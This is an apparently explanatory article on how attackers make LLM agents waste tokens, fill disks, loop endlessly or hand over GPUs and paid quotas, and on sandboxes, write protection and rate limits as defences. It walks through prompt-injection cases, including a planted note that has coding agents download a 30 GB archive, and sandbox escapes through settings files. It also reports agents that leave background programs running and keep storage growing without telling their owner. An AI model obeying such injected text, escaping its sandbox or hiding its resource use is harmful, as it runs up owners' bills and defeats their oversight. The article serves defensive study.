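Dong and colleagues calculated the costs from list prices without the discount for cached input, so the real bills would be lower. At this setting, more than 90% of the input was cached for every model. The discount can't eliminate the cost, because each round also adds new text.

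Because the agents could run programs, DeepSeek soon wrote a script to produce the long text, and Gemini did the same after writing some of it directly. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, compared with 267 for a normal request. Most of the wasted tokens were input, because the runtime sent OpenClaw's long instructions and the growing history to the model on every call. A defender who monitored only the length of the model's answers would have missed this waste.

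At this setting, Claude used the most tokens but still failed to return the expected data. It spent many of them on trial and error, and the conversation grew so long that the runtime condensed it. The cost estimate is less certain because the researchers had to combine token counts from before and after this. The run still shows that an attack can be expensive even when the agent never completes the attacker's procedure.

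### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

The amplification factor depends on the baseline, as with the token counts for the invoicing bug. The 20-call session used 115 times the input of its first call, but only 11.5 times the input of a normal session that finished in five calls with results of the same length.

The published figures differ in what they count as well as in the baseline:

| Source | What it counts | Baseline | Largest increase |
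|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in a session | The session's first call | 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | The same tasks with honest servers | 658 times |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output tokens per problem | The same agent without the hostile tools | 142.4 times |
| Li and Wang | Tool calls per question | The original wording | 3.6 extra calls |
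| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens per request | Normal requests to the same model | 16.4 times |

The attack with a factor of 14,293 isn't 100 times worse than the one with a factor of 142.4. The largest bill in Zhang and colleagues' priced sessions was $3.40, while Lee and colleagues' average for MiniMax-M2 would cost several times as much at the assumed price. Even this difference reflects how long each team let its agents run more than which attack is stronger. To set a budget, the invoicing developer needs the number of tokens or dollars per task and the limit that ended the test.

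### How a correct answer hides the cost

A developer whose tests pass has no reason to read through dozens of tool calls, so an attacker who wants the waste to continue benefits from letting the agent succeed. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues had their servers eventually return the real result, and they counted an attack as successful only if the agent also solved the task. With Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded on 96.2% of one set of tasks, while the agent solved 98.1% with non-malicious servers. Filters and model-based monitors that checked for suspicious text or unsafe behaviour rarely flagged these sessions.

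Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models' accuracy stayed between 90% and 102% of its normal level, while their token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8. A company that monitored only answer quality would have noticed almost no change. On a set of short coding problems, however, the attack would draw attention within a day, because three models fell below 10% accuracy. The agents ran out of budget in the loops or spoiled correct solutions while refining them.

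Extra calls and delays can also reveal an attack. In one of Dong and colleagues' sessions, the malicious skill added nine model calls and 56 seconds to a request to Gemini. A user might notice this in a chat window that shows every tool call. A terminal that displays only progress messages shows less, and when the agent runs on a schedule overnight, nobody is waiting for it. The calls still appear in the logs and on the bill, but a monthly bill combines them with everything else the company's agents did.

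Attacks are hard to detect by checking the cost of each session, because ordinary sessions vary so much. Among Zhang and colleagues' ordinary GPT-4o sessions, the median ratio of total to first input was 35.6 and the highest was 208.7. In their test with exactly four tool calls per session, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as ordinary work, well within the variation a developer would expect. Attacks at that level do little damage per session, so to waste a large sum, the attacker has to either make individual sessions unusually expensive, which a meter can detect, or add a little to a great many of them.

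## Tying up machines, storage, accounts and other agents

An agent can do a lot of damage with very few tokens. Suppose the stranger's note tells coding agents to download a large archive of sample invoices from a given address and run the invoicing program's tests against it. The model writes one short command, which downloads 30 GB of files, fills the developer's disk, keeps the processor busy for an hour, and returns one line of output when the tests pass. The session uses hardly more tokens than an ordinary test run.

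### When a resource becomes free again

A tool call can use up several things besides tokens, and the lasting harm depends on when each one becomes available again:

| Resource | What uses it | When it becomes available again |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Long calculations and test runs | When the program ends |
| Memory | Large files and stored results | When the program ends or discards the data |
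| Disk space | Downloads, logs and unpacked archives | When someone deletes the files |
| Process slots (the number of programs a system will run at once) | Background programs | When each program ends |
| A paid outside service | Requests that count towards a quota or a bill | When the provider resets the quota; the money is gone |

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., 2026) divides an agent's memory and disk use into three kinds. Short-lived resources are freed after a single request, long-lived ones when the chat session ends, and full-lifecycle ones only when someone cleans them up. An attacker has to exhaust a short-lived resource in one request, but can fill the other two kinds gradually through requests that each look reasonable.

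One agent that researchers examined downloads files for jobs such as literature reviews. Its developers had set a 30-second timeout, which limited each download to about 300 MB, and had capped the number of turns in a session. But the files stayed on the disk when the session ended, and anyone could start another. At 300 MB each, 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk. A 1 TB disk would take about 3,300, so a bigger disk only delays the failure. If the agent deleted its downloads at the end of every session, the existing limits would keep a single session to roughly 3 GB.

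Another popular agent could use up the machine's memory without a token count revealing the problem. It stored every tool result until the session ended but by default sent none of the old ones back to the model. The conversation therefore never reached the context window limit that stops an ordinary long conversation, and the stored results could keep growing.

A third agent fetched every web address the model listed, including repeats, and kept all the pages in memory until it had finished. A single request that made it fetch the same large file many times could crash it. Skipping duplicates would stop this attack, but a list of different large files could still crash the agent unless it capped the total size.

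### How AgentDoS finds these flaws

Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS to search for such flaws automatically. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs until something breaks. Conventional fuzzers alter inputs more or less at random, which would turn an English request into gibberish, so AgentDoS has a language model write the requests.

AgentDoS scans an agent's source code for operations that store data in memory or on disk, works out when the agent releases the data, and discards operations that a user can't influence or that already have a size limit. For each remaining operation, the language model writes a plausible request that should trigger it. AgentDoS sends the request to a running copy of the agent and scores the request on how close it came to reaching the operation and how much memory or disk it used. The language model then revises the most promising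 requests. If the agent keeps the data for a whole session, AgentDoS sends its requests within one session so the data can accumulate. It reports a flaw when the agent stops responding.

The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. By publication, 15 of the flaws had CVE numbers. They trace the flaws to two causes: developers keep intermediate data because they can't predict what the agent will need later, and the size limits they set are often incomplete. Much of what accumulates is of no use to the agent. In the five best-known agents, 62.1% of the operations that stored data permanently served the developers' own purposes, such as logging. The other 37.9% came from tools that downloaded files and never deleted them.

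The test conditions made crashes easy to produce. Each agent ran on its minimum required hardware, or on 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if its developers hadn't specified a minimum, while the test server offered 30 GB files. A larger machine would survive some of the requests that crashed these agents, though permanently stored files would still build up on it. The attacker also had to be able to message the agent directly, so the results mainly apply to agents on public websites. Because AgentDoS covers only memory and disk, the 36 flaws don't include any that tie up the processor, process slots or a paid service.

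These agents probably have more flaws of the same kind. Luo and colleagues calculate that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the known flaws, or 36 of 38. But they found the two it missed by checking only 103, or about 5%, of the operations it hadn't flagged. If that sample is typical, AgentDoS missed around 40 flaws and found only about half. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but 94.7% is almost certainly too high. One of the missed flaws was in an agent that deleted its downloads after each chat, but only from its working folder. A specially chosen filename could save a download outside that folder, where it stayed.

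These attacks can also be hard to trace. An attacker can fill most of the available space and then leave. When the next customer makes an ordinary request, the agent fails, and that customer appears to be the cause in the logs.

### Loops in the agent's own code

An agent can also tie up resources by never finishing. *Breaking Agents* (2024) was early work on attacks that mislead an agent into repetitive or irrelevant actions. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompt injections caused infinite loops with a success rate of over 80%. Models have since become harder to fool, but an agent may also loop because of how its developers wrote the surrounding software.

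Developers usually build agents on a framework, a package that supplies the loop of model calls and tool calls. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined what determines whether the loop continues after each turn in 17 widely used frameworks. In 13 of them, it normally depends on the model's output, such as whether the model has requested another tool. In three, the runtime controls it. The evidence for the remaining framework was incomplete. Many frameworks also offer a cap on the number of turns, but a developer can leave it out, set it too high or apply it to the wrong part of the program.

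Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such mistakes in 6,549 public projects built on eight current frameworks. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path through the program that keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps adding to stored data, without an effective limit. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it.

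When the model in a sample assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again. One or two retries are sensible, but this program sets no limit, and each attempt makes the history longer. An attacker would only need an input that reliably produces an empty or malformed answer, without having to persuade the model to do anything harmful. The fix is for the program itself to cap the number of retries.

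The researchers' scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a project's source code and maps the paths that lead back to an earlier step, including those the framework creates behind the scenes. It then checks whether each path has a limit. The scan found 340 possible failures, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14).

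A limit in the wrong place may not stop a loop. Suppose the invoicing company adds a second agent to review the coding agent's work, and caps the coding agent at 20 turns per attempt. If the reviewer rejects every attempt, the coding agent will keep starting again, so the company also needs to cap the number of attempts.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, which suggests that most developers either set a limit or get one from their framework's defaults. The true share is somewhat higher, because a check of alerts from other methods found seven failures that the scanner had missed. Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading the code and didn't measure how long any of these agents would run, so the exhausted API budgets they list as a consequence of 65 failures are only a possible outcome.

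A developer without the scanner could ask a coding agent to look for such loops. In the researchers' comparison, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, but it raised 140 alerts and hit a time limit or an error in 75 of 264 projects. The comparison favours the scanner because the scanner had already found all 68 failures. The scanner's results also varied because a language model filtered its candidates. Three identical runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the failures.

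Passing one kind of test is little evidence of passing the other. AgentDoS found no flaws in Bisheng, an open-source agent platform, but Hou and colleagues use it as their main example of an infinite loop. Bisheng's code keeps calling the model as long as each response includes a web search request.

### Loops between agents

Two agents can keep each other busy even if neither has a faulty loop in its code. Shapira and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with Ash, the OpenClaw agent from the constitution experiment, and Flux, another agent with the same owner. The idea came from a false alarm, when the owner saw the two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and shut Flux down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

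A researcher with no authority over the agents then made four attempts to start a real loop. The researcher first asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing changed, and Ash sensibly stopped after about three minutes. Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping condition, then reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly said the problems would include wasted resources and programs that were hard to stop, but it left the first two programs running.

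Those two programs needed no further calls to the model, so a cap on Ash's turns or tokens would not have stopped them. They would have kept using process slots and processor time until someone ended them.

In the third attempt, a conversation about recent projects, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researcher told each agent to reply to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents exchanged messages for about an hour, then ended the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. By then, without being asked, they had designed a protocol for working together and written a skill for it. Flux had also scheduled a job to keep checking for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

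A scanner like IAL-Scan could not have found the relay, because the loop came from instructions in a chat channel, not from either agent's code. A cap on turns per request might also have failed, since each message can count as a new request to the agent that receives it. The operator would need a limit on the whole exchange.

In a separate test, another researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a file for her and added to it after every exchange. Their owner could see storage use rising, but neither agent told him about the files. She then sent more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the email server stopped working normally.

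This took only about 100 MB, while each agent had a 20 GB disk, so the email server probably hit a smaller limit of its own. Large attachments can overwhelm a mailbox whether or not an agent reads it, so this part of the test reveals little about agents. The growing files are more relevant because the agents created them at a stranger's request, but the researchers stopped before the files caused any failure.

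Like the constitution experiment, these case studies show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Some of the researchers' observations suggest that such loops may be uncommon without an attacker. The agents rarely scheduled jobs unless told to, and they usually waited for further instructions even when their owner had asked them to work independently.

### Using the victim's resources for the attacker's own work

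In all these cases, the attacker gains nothing except the victim's loss. In resource hijacking, the attacker wants the resource itself. If the invoicing company owns a graphics processor (GPU) for training models, an outsider might get the company's agent to train the outsider's model on it. The outsider has a reason to use the GPU moderately, to avoid notice. A quota of ten GPU hours a day would prevent an outsider from blocking the machine for a week, but would still allow them to use ten hours every day.

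*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResourceHijackBench, a benchmark for these attacks. It has 300 scenarios with three prompts each, spread evenly over six categories of resource: computing power, credentials and permissions, quotas and budgets, identity and reputation, private knowledge, and communication channels. An agent consumes only computing power and quotas in the ordinary sense. Posting under a company's name, for example, misuses its authority without using anything up.

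Every case ran in a simulated environment that recorded the agent's tool calls, so an attack didn't count as successful just because the agent claimed to have done something. In OpenClaw, the attack success rate was 70.0% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 82.8% with Qwen3.8-Max, 84.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 89.6% with GPT-5.5. In Codex, it was 72.3%. Most of the failed attacks on Gemini failed because it didn't use the resource. Only 4.8% failed because the agent had safety concerns, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.5, so Gemini's lower attack success rate doesn't show that it was better at recognizing attacks.

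The researchers also had the attacker ask for the resource itself, such as the key to a paid service. These requests succeeded 3.4% to 7.6% of the time. An agent that refuses to hand over a key may therefore still use it for a stranger, and a filter that searches the agent's output for secrets would not detect this.

The high success rates may reflect a flawed setup, which lets strangers send requests without identifying them, rather than agents being fooled. Without a defence, OpenClaw received the attacker's message exactly as written, with no verified information about the sender. An agent that assumes its user is its owner would naturally run a training job when asked.

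Zeng and colleagues tested four defences in OpenClaw. One was a written policy in AGENTS.md. Two were existing products, AgentDoG and LlamaFirewall. The last was their own design, ResGate, which checks each request before the agent starts. A language model identifies what resource the request would use and how, and ordinary code then compares this with a fixed list of what the sender may do. These are the results in percent:

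| Defence | Attacks on computing power | Attacks on quotas and budgets | Attacks, all six categories | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Written policy | 42.2 | 68.9 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| AgentDoG | 76.0 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 85.9 |
| LlamaFirewall | 65.1 | 57.0 | 55.1 | 65.4 |
| ResGate | 12.7 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 89.3 |

The written policy lowered the attack success rate by 27.0 percentage points and the completion rate for authorized tasks by 25.8. LlamaFirewall lowered them by 29.0 and 25.0 points. Both defences seem to have made the agent do less of everything, with little ability to distinguish attacks from legitimate work. ResGate did much better because it had information about who was making the request, which the agent can't determine from the wording alone.

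Under the test's rules, an unidentified sender could only check a resource's status, so the attacks that got past ResGate must have done so because the language model mistook them for harmless status checks or for requests that involved no valuable resource. This happened most often with private knowledge, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded. Zeng and colleagues describe ResGate's model as small, but they used GPT-5.5 for this step in the experiments, so a cheaper model might make more mistakes.

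All the resources in the benchmark were simulated and each run lasted at most five minutes, so the results show how often an agent began using resources for an attacker, but not how much an attacker could have taken. In two demonstrations outside the benchmark, the researchers attacked agents they had deployed themselves. An agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used its paid model account to run an evaluation for the attacker, and an agent in a workplace chat group trained a model on the GPU available to it.

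ResGate would probably not protect the invoicing developer from the stranger's note. It checks only the initial request, which comes from a developer with permission to use every resource, and the agent reads the note later. LeechHijack, another hijacking attack, exploits the same gap by using a malicious MCP tool to slip the attacker's tasks into work the user requested. To catch either attack, a defence would have to check, each time the agent uses a resource, whether the user's task requires it.

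## Sandboxes and write protection

A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files, networks and processes the agent can reach. It applies these limits each time a program opens a file or a network connection, whereas ResGate checks only the initial request. The limits hold even if the model fully follows the stranger's note. But the operating system has no information about why a program opens a file, so it will allow a harmful write to a permitted folder and block a useful one to a forbidden folder.

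Agents usually combine a sandbox with approval prompts. According to course slides from UT Austin, the sandbox determines what the agent can touch, and the approval prompts determine when it must ask. The runtime checks each command before it runs to decide whether to ask, but Anthropic points out that a command may do more than its name suggests. For example, a request to run the invoicing program's tests looks harmless even if the agent has just written a test that deletes files. A sandbox restricts the test and every program it starts.

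### What each layer stops

OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes how Codex builds the file layer on Linux:

1. It makes the whole file system visible to the command, but read-only.
2. It makes the workspace (here, the invoicing repository) writable.
3. It makes a few folders inside the workspace read-only again, including the one that holds Codex's own settings.

The agent can therefore correct the date function. If it follows an instruction in the stranger's note to change a file in the developer's home folder, step 1 blocks the write. Step 3 blocks changes to Codex's project settings.

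Sandboxes often restrict reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. The developer can block those files. Claude Code can also mask a key, so that the command receives a placeholder and software outside the sandbox substitutes the real key only in requests to approved addresses.

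The network layer limits what a program can do with a file it has read. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network whose only way out is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested address against a list of allowed addresses. The list starts empty, and in ordinary use Claude Code asks the developer about each new address. This would stop the agent from downloading the stranger's 30 GB archive, unless the developer approved the address. It would also stop a hostile program from sending the developer's keys to its own server.

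The file and network layers depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits an agent could send out private keys, and that without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. By default, the proxy checks the destination address but not the encrypted contents, so if the developer permits a large code-hosting site where anyone can open an account, an attacker can receive stolen data there.

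The next layer restricts processes and system calls, which are a program's requests to the core of the operating system, the kernel. Codex on Linux gives a command its own view of running processes, stops it from gaining extra privileges and filters its network-related system calls. A hostile program started by the invoicing agent inside this sandbox could not tamper with the developer's editor or make itself an administrator.

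### Quotas on processor time, memory, processes and disk

The other layers control what a program can reach, but not how much it can use. That takes quotas. On Linux, a processor quota works by dividing time into short periods:

average number of processor cores available = quota ÷ period

saolalab's *Configuration Reference*, the documentation of a small agent project, sets both values to 100,000 microseconds by default, which gives each agent's container one core. If the stranger's note gets the tests to start eight demanding calculations, all eight must share that core, and the rest of the machine stays usable. The same project can limit memory and the number of processes. A limit on processes would contain a program that keeps starting copies of itself, and eventually a collection of background jobs like the ones Ash left running.

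GoClaw, a separate project from OpenClaw, gives an example sandbox with 512 MB of memory, one processor, a 300-second time limit and at most 1 MB of output. If the time limit applies to each command, the hour-long test run from the archive example would end after five minutes. The output limit is less useful for preventing a large bill, because 1 MB of text is about 250,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token, far more than a developer would want to pay for on every later model call.

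GoClaw's example has no limit on disk space. If a sandbox can write to a folder on the developer's own disk, downloads can fill that disk even when the processor and memory quotas work. A virtual machine can have a virtual disk of fixed size. An example configuration for clawctl, a program that creates virtual machines for OpenClaw, has four processors, 8 GiB of memory and a 50 GiB disk. That disk could hold only one copy of the stranger's archive, and files saved there would take up no more than 50 GiB of the developer's disk.

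A quota protects the machine, but the task may still fail. If an agent's tests exceed the memory limit, the operating system kills them, and the agent may run them again and use more tokens. Developers also have to add most quotas themselves. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as having two layers, one for files and one for the network, and OpenAI's list of protections for Codex on Linux includes no resource quotas.

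### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox runs a program on the developer's usual system with restrictions. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux agents commonly use bubblewrap. These sandboxes start quickly and take little effort to set up. They can restrict single commands or the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, covers only shell commands. Its file editor, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. Permission rules govern the editor, but the servers and hooks have the user's full access.

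A container gives a program its own file system, network and list of processes, but it shares the machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself expose the machine underneath. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as providing the strongest separation but requiring a lot of setup. For agents that work without approval prompts, Anthropic requires a boundary around the whole process, which can be a container, a virtual machine or a separate package that wraps all of Claude Code in an operating-system sandbox.

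The strength of the wall matters less if the agent's owner opens doors in it. A container with write access to the invoicing repository can damage the repository just as easily as an unconfined program can. Anthropic also warns that a container with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host machine. (Docker is the most common software for running containers.)

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* give the defaults for two other agents, which differ considerably from Claude Code's:

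| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | No |
| Kind | Operating-system sandbox | Operating-system sandbox | Docker container |
| What it covers once on | Shell commands and programs they start | Commands and programs they start | Tools, including the file editor, but not the runtime |
| Writable by default | Project folder and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders | A separate workspace inside the sandbox |
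| Network by default | No address until someone approves it | Off | Off |

Two of the three agents therefore run without a sandbox until someone turns one on. When OpenClaw's sandbox is on, the container's file system is read-only, its programs have none of the special privileges that Linux can grant, and tools can't access the agent's real workspace. OpenClaw can sandbox only the sessions that come from groups and channels, where strangers are most likely to write, and leave the owner's main session outside the sandbox.

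Commands can run outside a sandbox even when it is turned on. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, although an organization can make it refuse to start instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also offer to rerun it outside, and a developer's standing permission for that command also covers the second run. Anthropic provides a strict mode that prevents these reruns. OpenClaw similarly lets tools run outside the sandbox if the owner explicitly allows it.

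### The rule about permissions

Whatever decides the agent's permissions must lie outside what the agent can write. The Copilot, Amp and Kiro flaws all broke this rule. Let W be every file that the agent, or any program it starts, can create or change. Let P be every file that affects what the agent may do, now or the next time it starts. The rule is that the two sets have no member in common:

W ∩ P = ∅

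Both sets are larger than they look. W includes files that don't exist yet, because the agent can create them. P includes any script that runs outside the sandbox. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, for example, so developers often exempt them. Anthropic warns that if an exempt command reads its instructions from a file in the project folder, the agent can write that file and then run those instructions with the user's full access. The file therefore belongs to P, even though it doesn't look like a settings file.

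Moving the settings out of the workspace takes them out of W only if the agent can't write to the new location, as the Amp and Kiro cases show. A location that only an administrator controls is safer. OpenAI says that when it runs Codex internally, it lists the permitted sandbox modes in a requirements file separate from the ordinary settings. The list excludes full-access mode, so changing the ordinary settings would not be enough to remove the sandbox.

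Claude Code applies the rule only partly by default. A repository's settings can't switch off the file layer, but they can loosen the sandbox in other ways, such as by exempting commands from it. The stranger could therefore contribute a settings file that weakens the developer's sandbox. Claude Code ignores such settings if an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory.

### Read-only files and approval prompts

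A read-only mount makes the operating system refuse every write to a file or folder, whichever program attempts it. An approval prompt in the agent's file editor covers only writes made through that editor. *AI Coding Tools' Config Files Are Now an Attack Surface* mentions a demonstration by NVIDIA in which a malicious software package overwrote one of Codex's configuration files while the project was building. That write did not go through the agent's editor, so it would not have triggered a prompt there.

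This protection sometimes blocks ordinary work. Anthropic notes that Git commands for merging or switching versions fail when they need to replace a protected file. If a colleague of the invoicing developer legitimately updates a shared skill, the developer has to run the merge outside the sandbox. OpenClaw can mount its whole workspace read-only, but then the agent's editing tools stop working. That would suit an agent that reviews code, but not one that has to correct a date function.

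NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* describes an arrangement between these extremes. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package makes OpenClaw's settings folder unchangeable and gives the agent separate folders for its data, so the developer doesn't have to decide, file by file, what to protect in a folder that mixes the two. The design follows the rule closely, but NVIDIA is describing its own product and gives no test results.

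Approval prompts suit files that the developer occasionally wants the agent to change. The runtime must request approval before it writes, as Kiro's case showed, and the approval should apply only to the content the developer saw. *AI Coding Tools' Config Files* describes a flaw in Cursor, another code editor with an agent. Once a user had approved a tool server's configuration, Cursor still treated it as approved after someone changed the contents. The fix was to request approval again whenever the configuration changes.

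### Restarting from a known state

If the agent works in a container or virtual machine, the developer can delete that environment after each task and start a new one from a clean copy. This removes anything the agent installed there because of the stranger's note, even if no one noticed it. OpenClaw has a command that removes a sandbox so that the runtime builds a new one the next time it is needed.

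The developer has to know which storage survives a deletion. In the demonstration set-up in iximiuz Labs' *OpenClaw on K3s with agent-sandbox + gVisor Playground*, deleting the running container leaves the stored workspace in place, and the replacement container reconnects to it. Deleting the whole sandbox also removes the data. Restarting only the container would therefore leave a poisoned memory file in place.

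Developers often want to keep the workspace, in this case because it contains the corrected date function. The developer can carry over only the reviewed changes to the program and restore the settings, memory and skills from a copy made before the session. The developer also has to remove the stranger's note, or the new agent will read it again.

Restarting the agent can make things worse, because many runtimes load their settings and run start-up commands at launch. A hostile setting that did nothing during the session may take effect after a restart, so the developer has to restore the settings first.

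### How lists of protected files go wrong

Most coding agents have permission to write anywhere in the project except to a list of protected paths. This list satisfies the rule only if it contains every member of P in the project and the runtime enforces every entry.

*Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (mrubens, 2025) reports a gap in the write protection of Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside VS Code. Roo Code protected the folder where VS Code keeps a project's settings, but not separate workspace files, from which VS Code can also read settings and automated tasks. An attacker who influenced the agent could get it to write a task into a workspace file, and VS Code might run the task when the user next opened the workspace. The attack required the user to have switched on automatic approval of file writes, which is off by default. Roo Code 3.26.0 fixed the problem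 by adding workspace files to the list of protected files, so the agent now needs explicit approval to write them.

That fix closes the known gap but leaves the method unchanged. Developers of VS Code or any extension can introduce another settings file without notifying Roo Code's developers.

GitHub's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory on CVE-2026-25725, a flaw in how Claude Code's sandbox protected settings files. A project can have a shared settings file and a personal one in the same folder. On Linux, the sandbox made the personal file read-only but left the shared file unprotected if it didn't exist when Claude Code started. Because the folder was writable, malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook to it. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook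 would run outside the sandbox with the user's privileges.

Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) recorded no known exploitation at publication in February. The flaw would have affected the many repositories that have no shared settings file, and the invoicing repository might well be one of them.

Part of the cause is that the sandbox makes a file read-only on Linux by mounting it over itself, which it can't do if the file doesn't exist. Claude Code now puts an empty read-only placeholder at the missing path while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the placeholder remains, and later sessions can't save settings at that path until the developer deletes it.

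Codex had the same gap. Until March 2026, its sandbox protected the project's settings folder only if the folder already existed, so the agent could create a missing one without the usual approval. OpenAI now blocks the path whether or not anything is there. It also had to correct the macOS rules, so the mount problem doesn't fully explain the gap.

The repair applied only to that folder. OpenAI's *Commit Graph* records a change in April that kept the protection for a missing settings folder but skipped it for two other missing folders. According to OpenAI's documentation, one of these, `.agents`, is protected only "when it exists as a directory". This suggests that a developer could protect it by creating an empty `.agents` folder before starting the agent.

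The package that wraps the whole of Claude Code also has a timing problem on Linux, because it builds its list of forbidden paths only once, at launch. If the invoicing agent then copies another repository into the project, the copy's settings and hooks are unprotected. On macOS, the system checks each write as it happens, so new files are protected too. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything created by an unattended session.

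The reverse approach is to forbid writes everywhere except where the agent needs them. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a system, still in testing, that allows this because a rule for a folder overrides the rule for the folder above it. The invoicing developer could make the repository read-only and open only the folders that contain the program and its tests. The agent then couldn't create a settings file in the main folder, whatever its name. But it also couldn't update the list of software packages there without asking, and it could still create some settings files inside the open folders. Even so, mistakes are easier to notice in a list of permitted folders than in a list of forbidden files, because they usually produce an error message instead of staying hidden until an attacker finds them.

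### What a working sandbox lets through

*Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's announcement of its sandbox, states that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation is more careful and describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". The second description is correct, and bugs in the sandbox are only part of the reason.

A sandbox can't prevent an attacker from running up a bill through permitted services, as the hacked documentation server did by padding its answers to the invoicing agent. In Claude Code, a connection to an MCP server doesn't pass through the sandbox. Even if a container covered the whole agent, the developer would have permitted the connections to the server and the model, because the agent needs both. The padded answers arrive over the first connection and the bill grows over the second, so only a cap on spending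 can limit the damage. A sandbox can reduce some hijacking. For example, OpenClaw's containers can't use the machine's graphics processor unless the owner grants access, though the owner of an agent that trains models would have to grant it.

Sandboxes can also leave memory files writable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of protected project files and folders don't include CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the project's main folder, so the agent can still add the stranger's line about a needless search unless the developer protects the file separately. OpenClaw's default container would prevent this change because tools can't reach the real workspace, but it also stops them from updating the agent's long-term memory there.

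Harmful code can also leave the sandbox as part of the program itself. The agent has to be able to change the invoicing code, which will eventually run outside the sandbox, on the developer's computer or the company's server. The sandbox would contain a harmful line in the date function only during the agent's tests. Read-only settings don't help with this, so someone still has to review the code.

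Approval prompts depend on the person who reads them. *AI Coding Tools' Config Files* cites research in which 401 of 440 captured Codex sessions (91%) ran with approvals turned off. These sessions aren't a representative sample of Codex users, so the true share may be much lower. But any user who turns off approvals loses the protections that rely on them, including prompts about protected files. A read-only mount still works if the user has kept the sandbox on.

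Sandboxes can eliminate many permission prompts and make the remaining ones more useful. Claude Code can run a sandboxed command without asking the developer, because the operating system limits what the command can affect. A request to leave the sandbox then stands out more than it would among fifty requests to run tests.

Codex can also send its approval requests to a second agent. OpenAI stresses that this doesn't change the sandbox, so adding the reviewer doesn't open any new folders or addresses. The reviewer looks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, destructive actions and lasting reductions in security. If the review breaks down, the action doesn't run. The second agent doesn't get tired of reading requests, but it is also a language model, and the recent context it sees may include the stranger's text. The developer also pays for the model calls each review uses.

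## Rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers

Three kinds of limit can contain the bill an attacker runs up through connections that a sandbox has to allow. A rate limit caps consumption per unit of time. A budget caps total consumption for a task, session or account. A circuit breaker stops further calls once a measured quantity, such as the growth of the context, crosses a threshold. These limits work even if nobody recognizes the attack. They also apply to legitimate tasks, so the developer has to decide how much such a task may consume.

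### A rate limit bounds speed, not the total

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the documentation for its model service, describes a common design called the token bucket. A "token" here is a permit to make a request, not a piece of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at a rate of r permits per unit of time. Each request uses one permit, and the service rejects requests while the bucket is empty. During a period t, an agent can use at most the b permits in a full bucket plus the r·t permits that arrive in the meantime:

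requests in time t ≤ b + r·t

With a capacity of 10 and a refill rate of 10 a minute, an agent can make at most 20 requests in the first minute and 10 in each minute after that. The refill alone allows 14,400 requests a day, enough to run the 20-call session that cost $0.69 720 times, for about $497. Over a day, the capacity b adds little to the total, which keeps growing as long as the attack lasts.

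Limiting the number of requests also doesn't account for their size. The first call in that session processes 2,000 tokens and the last processes 21,000, but each uses one permit. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A limit on input tokens caps what an agent can spend on them in a day. At 50,000 a minute, an agent could process 72 million input tokens a day, which would cost $216 at $3 per million.

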